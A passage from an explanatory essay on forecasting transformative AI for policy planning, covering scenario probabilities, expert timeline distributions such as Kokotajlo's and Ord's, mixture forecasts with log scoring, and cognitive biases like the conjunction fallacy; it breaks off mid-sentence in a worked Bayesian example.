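The IMF's two scenarios show how readers can mistake a label for a probability. Barhoumi and colleagues named the slower scenario "baseline diffusion", but also wrote that policymakers cannot assume any single baseline future for AI. When Li presented the scenarios in April, he urged governments "not to lock your policy into one view". But according to News Ghana, he also distinguished the most likely baseline from less probable outcomes with a large impact. An official who heard him could easily conclude that the IMF expects the slower scenario. Yet that scenario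 also has AI matching human experts by the early 2030s, which is far from a consensus view.

### The case against numbers

Opponents of probabilities argue first that nobody knows enough to assign them, since a figure like the ministry's 40% isn't based on a count of past cases. A number also sounds more precise than the event it describes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that in one large survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The two events sound similar, so a minister who asks for "the probability of transformative AI by 2050" could get very different answers depending on which one her analysts have in mind.

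It is also unclear what a scenario's probability would refer to. A detailed story almost never comes true exactly. If CFG's nine questions were independent and each had a 50% chance of a yes, any one combination of answers would have a probability of 1 in 512, or about 0.2%. A useful probability has to cover a group of similar futures, and the planners decide where each group begins and ends. They can make a plateau look less likely by dividing it into three scenarios.

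The other main objection is that probabilities draw attention to the most likely scenario. If the minister hears that a bust has a 60% chance and a boom 40%, she or he may build only for the bust, which defeats the purpose of having two scenarios. This worry is serious, but it concerns how people use probabilities. Analysts could present the same 40% as "four chances in ten that the country runs short of power" and get a different reaction.

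### The case for numbers

Without probabilities, every scenario in a set looks equally likely. Suppose an official therefore gives each scenario in a set the same probability. She would put the chance of a plateau at one in four using the OECD paper, one in five using CFG's five scenarios, and zero using the IMF's two, even though nothing about AI had changed. Because CFG chose some of its scenarios for their relevance to policy, counting them is an especially poor way to judge how likely they are.

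Few people do this consciously. More often, users supply their own weights without mentioning them. The minister may think a boom has a 10% chance while her deputy thinks 60%, and they can argue for months about land and permits without discovering that they disagree about the odds. If they wrote their numbers down, they would quickly see the disagreement. In *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive model by the AI company Anthropic, users enter how capable they expect AI to be and how widely they expect people to use it, then see how their expectations compare with those of others.

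Planners also need some idea of likelihood to decide what to leave out. A ministry cannot prepare for everything that might happen, and calling a scenario "plausible" already means its probability is above some unstated minimum.

Analysts can give a range of probabilities instead of a precise number or none at all, and neither side's argument rules this out. Those who can't agree on 40% may agree on "somewhere between 20% and 60%", which reflects their uncertainty but still treats a boom as a real possibility. That may be all the minister needs to decide on a cheap precaution like reserving land. It wouldn't be enough to decide whether to order 18 extra gigawatts if that choice depends on whether the probability is closer to 20% or 60%.

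### The same dispute in climate science

Climate scientists argued about this two decades earlier. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. It gave them no probabilities and described them as equally valid. Using these scenarios, the panel projected in 2001 that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8 °C between 1990 and 2100. Outcomes in that range would run from a manageable problem for many countries to a catastrophe.

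The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001. He argued that policymakers need to know whether warming of 5.8 °C is about as likely as 2 °C or a remote possibility, and that they will guess if the experts refuse to tell them. He thought it better for the people who understood the scenarios to make the estimates, however subjective.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped lead the work on the scenarios, replied in the same journal. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences come from repeated measurements, but the world's economy will go through the 21st century only once. Emissions depend on choices people have not yet made. They feared that policymakers would mistake expert guesses for knowledge and stop taking the uncertainty seriously.

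Part of this reply applies especially to futures that policy can change. When a government asks how likely high emissions are, the answer depends partly on what it decides to do. Forecasters can account for this by estimating probabilities conditional on a policy, such as the chance of high emissions with and without a carbon tax. There are still no repeated cases, however, and on this point the two sides disagreed about what a probability is. Schneider would use the word for a considered degree of belief, whereas Grübler and Nakicenovic wanted it to be based on observed frequencies.

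Later events mostly support Schneider. Around 2011, climate researchers introduced four new pathways, again without probabilities. The highest, RCP8.5, involved a huge expansion of coal use. It was near the top of what researchers had projected for a world without climate policy, and it was useful for studying severe warming. But many scientific papers and news reports called it "business as usual", as if it were the expected result of taking no further action. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in Nature that this was misleading and that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the pathway that same year, arguing that it was useful for studies up to mid-century because total emissions since 2005 had closely matched it.

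RCP8.5 had no official probability, so its users assigned their own, as Schneider had predicted, and many gave the most weight to this most extreme pathway. But an official probability might not have helped. Experts in 2011 could well have overestimated future coal use, since the fall in solar prices surprised most of them, and their estimate would have carried official authority. Describing RCP8.5 as a high-end case wherever it was used would have prevented much of the confusion. The IMF's "baseline" could use a similar description.

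### RAND's advice on using forecasts

Sarma and colleagues, who reviewed AGI forecasting methods for RAND, are closer to Grübler and Nakicenovic. They advise planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as point estimates to optimise around. Their model is defence planning, where the military prepares for a possible attack on Taiwan without waiting for agreement on how likely one is. They recommend that planners spend less time debating precise probabilities and more on plausible, consequential scenarios that have not received enough preparation.

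Sarma and colleagues consider trends in computing power and investment informative about the near future. For the longer term, they think forecasting is useful mainly because the process brings together scattered information and clarifies the options. They also recommend that agencies specify in advance which observations would make them reassess their plans.

Their most useful suggestion is to ask for conditional forecasts. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether she can change it. She would learn more from a pair of forecasts, such as the chance of a power shortage in 2035 if the ministry secures permits this year and the chance if it doesn't.

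The comparison with defence planning works best for preparations that cost little to keep ready. A contingency plan for an unlikely war is cheap to write, but the ships needed to fight it are expensive, and defence ministries consider likelihood when they decide what to buy. The advice to look beyond probabilities is therefore more useful for choosing which scenarios to plan for than for deciding how much to spend on each.

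RAND discloses that large language models (GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus) drafted most of this review, while human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The review recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, which is awkward for a text about the future of AI drafted largely by three AI companies' models. The advice should still be judged on its arguments, and human planners have long made its main points.

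### Attaching forecasts to scenarios

In a 2020 Foreign Affairs article, Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his research on forecasting, proposed a way to combine the two methods. They note that policymakers can't avoid forecasting. Anyone who proposes a tax cut to boost growth, for example, is predicting that it will work. But forecasters do best on narrow questions that they can check within a year or so, and strategy concerns broad futures much further off.

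Their solution is to give each scenario a cluster of small questions. Planners write the scenarios in the usual way, then ask what would happen early on if the world were heading towards each one. They turn these early events into questions with dates and clear rules for what counts as a yes, and forecasters estimate the probability of a yes. A single answer is weak evidence about which future is coming, but a whole cluster can be stronger evidence. The planners also get a record of how accurate the forecasters were.

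RAND and Metaculus, a website on which people publish and score forecasts, turned this idea into a procedure in 2026. Anca Agachi, Miriam Pasternak Jørgensen and Molly Hickman call it integrated strategic forecasting. The invented example of the energy ministry can show what each of its five steps involves:

1. *Scope.* The organisers agree with the ministry on the topic, the period and who needs the results. The topic is the demand of data centres for electricity up to 2035.

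2. *Decomposition.* Experts write the scenarios and break each into drivers, smaller drivers and signals. In a boom, one driver is the willingness of companies to let AI work unsupervised. A smaller driver behind it is who pays when the AI makes a mistake, and a signal would be that large insurers start to cover such mistakes. The team then turns the signal into a question: "Will at least three of the country's ten largest insurers offer this cover by 31 December 2027?" It keeps the questions with a high *value of information*, meaning that the answer could change a decision. Whether an AI model wins a mathematics contest may be easy to forecast, but the ministry would order the same number of power stations either way.

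3. *The map.* The team arranges the questions under their signals and drivers. Drivers that matter a lot and are very uncertain get priority, and gaps become visible, such as a bust scenario with hardly any questions attached.

4. *Tracking.* Forecasters update their probabilities and give reasons, and the team carries both back into the scenarios. If a question turns out in a way that contradicts an important assumption, the experts rewrite the scenario.

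5. *Briefing and repetition.* The ministry hears how the scenarios and forecasts have changed, ideally just before it sets its annual budget, and the work begins again.

Metaculus has illustrated the map with the question of how the AI landscape will change now that companies sell agents as desktop products. Its own AI software generated the map, which saves experts much of the time it takes to break scenarios into dozens of questions. People still have to check whether the questions matter to the decision, because a language model can produce a long, tidy list in which none do.

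The procedure addresses several objections to probabilities. Forecasters assign probabilities to small events, so they can build a track record, and nobody has to estimate the probability of an entire boom. The procedure also gives the minister something more definite than a set of stories.

Inferring a scenario from a cluster of forecasts still requires judgment. Suppose forecasters correctly give a 70% chance that applications for new data centres will halve next year. One adviser concludes that AI is heading for a bust, while another concludes that chips have become more efficient and AI is doing better than ever. They agree about every forecast but disagree about the scenario because they have different models of how the industry works. The cluster can settle this only if it also includes a question about efficiency.

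### Does it improve decisions?

The evidence for the accuracy of forecasts is better than the evidence for their usefulness. New forecasting methods have outperformed even highly trained intelligence analysts, according to *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a research review by fp21, a group that wants to reform how the US makes foreign policy. The review also describes much of the research as immature.

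Accurate forecasts seem to have had little influence on what governments do. fp21's *Forecasting in Policymaking* cites a study of two US government efforts, including a forecasting tournament of the Director of National Intelligence, which found that policymakers essentially ignored the results. The fp21 report adds that nobody has done the research needed to know whether such techniques can become part of policymaking. Sarma and colleagues blame this neglect partly on the forecasting questions, which rarely showed how a decision would affect the outcome. The combined method might do better because it starts with the decision. RAND's *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* similarly recommends adding forecasts to methods that intelligence analysts already use, including scenario planning. Both proposals are reasonable, but neither includes a test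 of whether it works.

Scenario planning can miss major events, and combining it with forecasting does not fix this. Singapore's government, which has used scenario planning extensively, found that it did not help to anticipate the attacks of 11 September 2001 or the SARS epidemic of 2003. Forecasting questions that planners derive from their scenarios will miss such events too, because they cover only futures that the planners have imagined.

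Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman describe their approach as exploratory, and no study seems to have compared decisions made with and without it yet. Researchers could do this by giving many teams of officials the same budget problem, letting some use scenarios, some forecasts and some both, and comparing how their plans perform when the researchers reveal what happened. For AI, the real results may take ten years to arrive. In the meantime, an agency that tries the method can at least write down its intended decision before each briefing and check afterwards whether the briefing changed it.

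## What a single number or story leaves out

None of the energy ministry's analysts expected demand to match the average of 9.2 gigawatts, and an average growth rate can mislead in the same way. Suppose a finance minister thinks the economy will grow by 8% a year in an AI boom and shrink by 2% a year in a bust, and considers the two equally likely. The average is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3% a year, which is typical of an ordinary good decade but occurs in neither scenario.

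Over ten years, an economy of size 100 would grow to 216 in the boom or shrink to 82 in the bust. A minister who sets pensions and public investment for 3% growth is planning for an economy of 134. Her plan will be 38% too small if the boom comes, and if the bust comes she will have made promises that suit an economy 64% larger than the one she can tax.

The answer also depends on what she averages. The mean of 216 and 82 is 149, which would take growth of about 4% a year. Computer models that forecast AI can produce a similar discrepancy. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) distinguishes the median arrival date across many runs of its model from the date the model gives when every input is set to its median. The two dates sometimes differ significantly.

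Averages work well for an insurer with thousands of houses, because in most years the number of fires is close to the average. But a boom or a bust affects the whole economy at once, and the country gets only one of them. The 3% plan could still be a sensible compromise. It will be off by five points either way, while a plan for 8% has an even chance of being off by ten. If a ten-point error does more than twice the harm of a five-point error, the 3% plan does less harm on average. The minister can work this out only if her advisers show her both scenarios.

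### Kokotajlo's distribution

An average date can't be calculated for an event that may never happen, because "never" has no date to put into the average. Forecasters therefore usually report a mode or a median. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led *AI 2027*, publishes his whole distribution for the arrival of AI that can match or beat the best human experts at almost any kind of mental work. The philosopher Toby Ord examined that distribution in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026).

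| Summary | Kokotajlo's figure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2028 | He gave only a 27% chance that such AI would exist by then. |
| Median | 2030 | He gave a 10% chance that it would come within a year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. |
| 80% interval | 2027 to some time after 2050 | About two thirds of the probability inside the interval falls before 2033. Another 20% lies outside it. |
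| Likeliest US presidential term | The next one (2029–2033), at 35% | He gave 28% to the current term, 13% to the one after next and 24% to all later ones. |

Ord thinks almost everyone who hears "4 years" will take it to mean roughly three to five. He imagines a smart policymaker who hears the full explanation and concludes that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen, since it could be next year or six presidential terms away. Ord admits that this conclusion understates how much information the distribution contains, but he prefers it to "4 years".

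The figures for presidential terms can also mislead. In March 2026 the current term had less than three years left, so its 28% probability works out to about 10% a year, and the next term's to just under 9%. The next term is the most likely only because it is longer than what remains of the current one. A government that prepared only for the next term would ignore the period with the highest probability per year.

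A full distribution also shows how the forecast should change if such AI hasn't arrived by a given date. If it hasn't arrived by January 2029, the 28% for the current term drops out and the remaining 72% has to be scaled up to 100%. The next term then gets 35/72, or 49%, the one after it 18%, and all later ones 33%. Kokotajlo would also take into account whatever he had learned about AI by then. The date passing would not by itself refute him, though anyone who remembered only "2028" would probably think it had.

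Kokotajlo has since moved his forecast earlier. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, Kokotajlo's new median is November 2028, with a 23% chance by the end of 2027 and 2028 as the most likely year. Another reader, commenting on Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), put the median less than two and a half years away, and Lifland replied without disputing it. If these readers are right, Kokotajlo's estimate of the chance by the end of 2028 has roughly doubled, from 27% to a little over half. The most likely year is 2028 in both forecasts, so someone who followed only that year would have missed the change.

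Some of the change in the forecasts may come from how the question was defined. The August forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The AI Futures Project concedes that it had not been clear about this before. To estimate when such AI will arrive, an official has to account for any slowdown herself.

### One story out of many

A detailed scenario leaves out even more than a date does. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the goal that the AI in the story ends up with, and adds that any specific goal would have been unlikely. Even a story made only of likely steps can be improbable as a whole. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance given the ones before, the full story has about an 11% chance.

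*AI 2027* is a boom scenario with two endings, and AI progress doesn't stall in either. Yet in a 2025 interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, put the probability of a long plateau at 10–20%, while his median was 2029. Someone who read only the story could not have known that he took the technical half of a bust seriously.

According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, implied that it had been confident of 2027. They also compared its old mode with new figures closer to a median. In the distribution that Ord examined, the mode was 2028 and the median 2030, so a journalist who quoted the mode in spring and the median in autumn would report a two-year delay even if Kokotajlo hadn't changed a single probability. The project accepts some of the blame, because it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

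### Ord's argument from disagreement

Ord wants people to have neither short timelines nor long ones, but broad ones. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Well-informed people disagree widely about when AI will transform the world. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly come by 2030. Ege Erdil, who co-founded the research organisation Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.
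2. The disagreement has lasted although both sides respond to evidence. As AI improved, the optimists and the sceptics both moved their dates earlier.
3. Some of these people are your epistemic peers, meaning that they are about as likely as you to be right. When you and a peer disagree, the peer sees things more clearly about half the time.
4. They come from different fields, and no single person is in a good position to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb.
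5. A narrow distribution gives almost no probability to the dates that some of your peers expect. It treats them as almost certainly wrong, although you have accepted that they are as likely to be right as you are.
6. Your distribution should therefore be broad enough to include those dates.

The example of Amodei and Erdil is weaker than it looks, because they are forecasting different events. Ord himself lists using the same words for different things as a common error in an interview with Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. A dispute only about words would be no reason for uncertainty about any particular event, but forecasters also disagree when they answer the same question. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra all estimated when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and their medians were very different.

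Sharing a model doesn't remove the disagreement either. Kokotajlo and Lifland work in the same organisation with the same model, but in January 2026 their medians for expert-level AI were about four years apart. Lifland guesses that, apart from the model's inputs, the biggest difference behind their dates for automated coding is what the AI Futures Project page calls "a pure vibes-level difference". In August the gap was still about as large, which Lifland found somewhat concerning.

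Ord's second argument, which doesn't depend on treating anyone as a peer, is that the experts' own distributions are broad. Even someone who trusted Kokotajlo completely would have to allow for dates from 2027 to after 2050. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. Ord's own 80% interval runs from three years to 100, and his median is 2038.

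### Objections to the argument

Some experts deserve more weight than others. Amodei sells AI, some academics have built careers on doubting it, and a few people have thought about the question for longer. But unequal weights rarely make the combined forecast narrow. If you trust one expert four times as much as another, and the first gives a 90% chance of transformative AI by 2035 while the second gives 20%, the weighted average is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 20 = 76%. That leaves 24% for later or never. To get 90%, you would have to ignore the second expert entirely.

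The choice of experts is a more serious problem. People who expect transformative AI soon are more likely to make a career of studying it, so a panel of specialists is probably biased toward early dates. Lifland once corrected for this in his own forecasts, as he recalls in the AI Futures Project's January post. A panel of economists might be biased toward late dates. Different panels will produce different distributions, and Ord's argument includes no rule for choosing the panel.

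Experts also make the same mistakes, because they read the same papers and look at the same charts. A standard formula gives the effect. If n forecasters each have a typical error of s, and the correlation between any two errors is r, then the typical error of their average is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

If 30 experts are each typically wrong by 10 years and their errors are independent, their average will typically be wrong by only 1.8 years. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be wrong by 7.2 years, about as much as the average of two independent experts. The 0.5 is an invented figure, but some forecasts do depend on each other. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and another researcher when estimating how fast AI's boost to programmers is growing. Treating Kokotajlo and Lifland as two separate votes therefore counts some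 of Lifland's opinion twice.

When experts' errors are correlated, their consensus is less trustworthy, including a consensus on the middle of the distribution. Because they might all be wrong in the same way, a forecast should cover a wider range of outcomes than their disagreement suggests.

The third objection is that a wide range can become an excuse for not analysing anything. A forecast of "between three years and a hundred" takes little thought, and events are unlikely to prove it wrong. Ord warns that ministers may pick whichever date in the range suits them, which he compares to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year because the experts also find it credible that it won't. Ministers may also wait for the uncertainty to go away, which he expects to happen only when it is too late for most responses.

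Neither warning quite answers the objection, since a forecaster could avoid both abuses and still be lazy. The objection fails because choosing a broad range leaves most of the forecast undecided. Of two distributions that both run from 2029 to 2126, one can give 5% to the next five years and the other 40%, and choosing between those figures takes analysis. Ord does some of it. He told Wiblin, for instance, that even if the length of task AI can complete keeps growing on trend, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. A broad forecast also loses points under a scoring rule. A forecaster who spreads her probability evenly over a century gives 1% to each year, and she will score much worse than a colleague who gave 10% to the right year.

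(Ord also thinks that broad timelines should change how people divide their work between quick and slow projects.)

### The case for a mixture forecast

A mixture forecast combines several predictions by averaging their probabilities, weighted by how much one believes each, rather than averaging their dates. If one expert is nearly sure of 2028–2032 and another of 2043–2047, the average date is around 2037, which both consider almost impossible. An equal mixture gives about half the probability to each period and almost none to 2037. Ord thinks one could do a lot worse than a mixture of the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil.

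The mathematical case for mixtures uses the logarithmic score. If a forecaster gave probability p to what happened, her loss is −ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. If she gave an event 80% and it happens, her loss is 0.22. If it doesn't happen, her loss is 1.61, because she gave the actual outcome 20%. If she was certain and wrong, her loss is infinite. The forecaster with the smallest total loss ranks first, and a forecaster minimises her expected loss by stating the probabilities she believes.

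Now take two models, one expecting a boom and one a bust, that both give probabilities for a series of yes/no events. A forecaster starts with half her belief in each and updates by Bayes' rule, which works as follows:

1. Let a₁ and b₁ be the probabilities that the boom model and the bust model gave to what actually happened in the first event. The forecaster's own probability for it was m₁ = ½a₁ + ½b₁.
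2. She multiplies her weight on each model by the probability it gave to the outcome, then divides by m₁ so that the weights add up to one. The new weights are ½a₁/m₁ and ½b₁/m₁. The model that predicted better gains weight.
3. For the second event, her weighted average is m₂ = (½a₁a₂ + ½b₁b₂)/m₁. Multiplying both sides by m₁ gives m₁m₂ = ½a₁a₂ + ½b₁b₂.
4. The same cancellation happens every time. If A and B are the products of all the probabilities that the two models gave to the actual outcomes, the product of her own is M = ½A + ½B.
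5. B can't be negative, so M is at least ½A. Taking logarithms, −ln M is at most −ln A + ln 2. The same holds for B.

Her total loss therefore never exceeds that of the better model by more than ln 2, or about 0.69. This is true for any number of events and any outcomes, and she doesn't have to know in advance which model is better.

A forecaster who commits to a model that gives 80% to events that happen 30% of the time has an expected log loss of −0.3 ln 0.8 − 0.7 ln 0.2 = 1.19 per event. The right model, which gives them 30%, has an expected loss of −0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.7 ln 0.7 = 0.61. The difference is about 0.58 per event, or 5.8 after ten events, and it keeps growing. The table shows the totals if exactly three of ten events happen.

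| Forecaster | Total loss | Behind the right model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the right model (30%) | 6.11 | 0 |
| Starts with half on each model and updates | 6.80 | 0.69 |
| Always says 55%, the midpoint | 7.38 | 1.27 |
| Commits to the wrong model (80%) | 11.94 | 5.83 |

By the end, the forecaster who updates puts 99.7% of her weight on the right model. The one who always says 55% also took both models seriously at the start, but he never learns from the results, so the bound doesn't apply to him and he falls further behind with every event. Considering two views helps a forecaster much less if the weights on them never change.

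She doesn't have to start at even odds. If she starts with a weight of w on the model that turns out better, she can fall behind it by at most −ln w, which is 2.3 for a weight of 10% and 4.6 for 1%. If the weight is zero, there is no limit on how far she can fall behind.

### What the bound does not cover

The bound is most useful over a long series of events, but transformative AI will arrive at most once. For a single event, a loss of 0.69 means only that the mixture gave the actual outcome at least half the probability that the better model gave it. To benefit from updating, a forecaster needs models that also predict smaller things, such as next year's AI revenue or the number of new data centres.

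The score also doesn't depend on what is at stake. A wrong forecast about a chess tournament affects it as much as an equally wrong one about a blackout. A forecaster could stay within 0.69 of the best model and still advise the energy ministry badly if her one large error was on the question its power stations depended on.

If both models are bad, the mixture will be bad too. Suppose the events happen 30% of the time, but one model assigns them a probability of 80% and the other 90%. However carefully the forecaster updates, she will soon put nearly all her weight on the 80% model, and her log loss will be about 0.58 higher per event than it would have been with the right model. Similarly, a mixture of two scenarios, a rapid boom and a complete plateau, could do badly if AI improves quickly but spreads slowly.

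The AI Futures Project's own forecast combines three methods for predicting when AI will automate coding. One extrapolates the length of tasks that AI can complete, another extrapolates the speed-up that programmers get from AI, and the third extrapolates the revenue of AI companies. Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because all three gave similar dates. But he had guessed the inputs for all three himself, and the project acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Halstead thought the model's results were too confident. He lowered its probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

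A forecaster can make a similar correction by adding a third model that gives 50% to every event. With equal starting weights, the most she can fall behind the best model rises from 0.69 to ln 3, or 1.10. In the example with the two bad models, the 50% model is the best of the three, and its loss is only 0.08 more per event than the right model's. After ten events she would expect to be at most about 1.9 behind the right model, compared with at least 5.8 for the mixture of two.

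## How commitment to one scenario affects judgment

People don't update their beliefs exactly as Bayes' rule prescribes, although the arithmetic of mixture forecasts assumes they do. They seem to do worse once they have settled on one account of the future. In experiments, people judged an outcome more likely after reading a detailed story about it or explaining how it could happen, even when they had learned nothing new. Considering a second scenario can reduce this effect, but it can also lead people to overestimate the probability of every scenario they consider.

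### Detail makes a story convincing

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland *and* a complete suspension of relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

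An invasion and a suspension can't be more probable than a suspension, because relations could also break down for other reasons. In general, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). Yet the estimates for both events together were more than three times as high as those for a suspension. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

Details seem to have the most effect when they supply a cause that people hadn't thought of. The Istanbul forecasters gave a 30% drop in American oil consumption a probability of 0.22%, and gave the same drop together with a dramatic rise in oil prices a probability of 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that this increase was smaller because anyone who imagines such a drop already has high prices in mind. In another test, students read about a businessman under police investigation, and 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict.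 The share was 50% among students who were instead given the possibility that he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police.

The proposed explanation is that people confuse the chance of both events happening with the chance of the second happening if the first does. If Russia invaded Poland, a break in relations might well have a 50% chance. If the invasion had a 0.4% chance, the chance of both would be only 0.2%. But the 50% comes to mind more easily and raises people's estimates.

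The Istanbul forecasters may not have made a mistake. Each saw only one version of the question, and anyone who had never considered an invasion of Poland learned something from reading about it. So 0.47% may have been the better estimate, and the estimate from the group without the story too low. But this objection can't explain the errors of people who see both options side by side. Tversky and Kahneman described to 142 students a fictional woman named Linda, who is 31, outspoken and concerned about discrimination. They asked whether it was more probable that she is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

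Knowing the subject doesn't seem to protect people from this error, but statistical training does to some extent. When physicians ranked a patient's possible symptoms, an average of 91% ranked an unlikely symptom as more probable when combined with a typical one than alone. In a version of the Linda problem with a rating scale, 82% of students without statistical training made the error, compared with 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that the fallacy can disappear when the question is about frequencies (Collins, *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*). An official could therefore ask how many of 100 possible futures contain a break in relations, and how many of those also contain an invasion.

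Stories also make an outcome reached by a chain of likely steps look more probable than one that could come about in many unlikely ways, because the chain makes a better story. Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a careful plan, whose success is easy to imagine but whose failure could have any number of causes. Suppose that five independent events could each halt the construction of data centres, and that each has a 10% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Readers would rightly find a scenario about any one of these events improbable, and could easily conclude that a halt is improbable too.

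Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but that planners who rely mainly on them to estimate probabilities can be badly misled.

### Explaining an outcome raises confidence in it

Writing a scenario probably affects people's judgment more than reading one. In *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, Koehler (1991) reviewed experiments that asked people to explain or imagine a possibility, and found that they then expressed more confidence that it was true. He argues that people do this by temporarily assuming the possibility is true and checking how well it fits the evidence. While they assume it, they change what information they look for and how they interpret it, and they pay less attention to the alternatives.

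Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that explaining why a claim might be true was enough to shift students' judgment toward it. The students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw a few of each one's answers on a test of risk-taking. Half of each firefighter's answers were risky and half were cautious, so the information showed no connection between risk-taking and success. Some students then had to imagine that risk-takers make better firefighters and write down why this might be so. Others had to explain why risk-takers might make worse ones. All the students, including a group that had explained nothing, then estimated the real correlation on a scale from −1 (perfect negative) to 1 (perfect positive). The average estimate was 0.65 among those who had explained a positive relationship, 0.32 among those who had explained nothing, and −0.17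 among those who had explained a negative relationship.

All of these students had the same evidence, and the instructions told them that the relationship was imaginary. Other researchers have found the effect with elections, sports matches and people's own future success. The psychologist Craig Anderson found that the effect lasted at least a week.

A scenario team does the same task for months. Its members assume that AI becomes transformative, or that it stalls, and work out how that could happen. Some of their added confidence may be justified, because months of research can turn up evidence that a few minutes of writing about firefighters can't. But they will find it hard to tell how much of their confidence comes from the evidence and how much from writing the scenario.

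### Two readings of the same evidence

Once people hold a view, they judge evidence against it more harshly. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (1979), Lord, Ross and Lepper studied 48 students, half in favour of the death penalty and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of both. The researchers switched the methods of the two studies for half of the students, so neither side could have preferred the study that supported its view simply because the method was better.

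Guess and Coppock (2020) later repeated the procedure with 118 people online. The table gives the average answers in both experiments, on a scale from −8 to 8.

| | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, repeat | Opponents, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How convincing is the study that finds deterrence? | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.0 | −1.5 |
| How convincing is the study that finds none? | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.7 |
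| How has your support for the death penalty changed after reading both? | +1.5 | −1.7 | +2.6 | −3.1 |

Both times, each side found the study that agreed with it more convincing. This is probably because people spend longer on arguments against their beliefs and look harder for ways to refute them, as Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*.

The last row of the table is much more controversial. Lord and his colleagues famously concluded that mixed evidence drives people further apart, but they relied on students' own reports of how much their views had changed and had no comparison group that read something else. According to Guess and Coppock, researchers who measured attitudes before and after the reading did not find polarisation. Kuhn and Lao's *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* (1996) describes polarisation as real but infrequent. When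 Guess and Coppock randomly varied which studies people read, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence, so people can evidently think poorly of a study and still learn from it.

It can also be reasonable to distrust a surprising study. If the theory that chips will keep getting cheaper is well supported, a single report that they won't is more likely than usual to contain an error. But it is a mistake to count the same belief twice, by discounting studies because they contradict the theory and then treating the lack of good contrary studies as further support for it.

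A minister with one adviser predicting a boom and another predicting a bust should expect good evidence to bring their views closer together, though perhaps slowly. Meanwhile, both may sincerely tell her that the latest report supports their side.

### Experts who know one big thing

Philip Tetlock studied these habits in 284 experts on politics and economics. He collected their probability forecasts between 1987 and 2003 and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that many of the experts did worse than chance, and that all did worse than simple rules such as extending the current trend.

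Tetlock used a questionnaire to place the experts on a scale between two styles of thinking. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to as many subjects as they can and are confident in their forecasts. "Foxes" combine many smaller ideas and have more doubts about grand theories and their own ability to predict. Foxes often said "maybe", while hedgehogs were more likely to say "moreover" than "however", according to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*.

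Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and better at discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to the events that happened than to those that didn't. Tetlock also examined how much the experts changed their beliefs after a surprise. He had asked them beforehand how likely an event was if their own view of the world was right and how likely it was if a rival view was right, and he used their answers to calculate how much Bayes' rule required them to change their beliefs. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that foxes made about 59% of the required change and hedgehogs 19%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in the view that had just failed.

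An invented example gives a sense of these percentages. An analyst puts 80% on a boom model, which gives AI companies' revenue a 90% chance of rising next year, and 20% on a bust model, which gives it a 30% chance. Revenue doesn't rise. By Bayes' rule, her belief in the boom model should become

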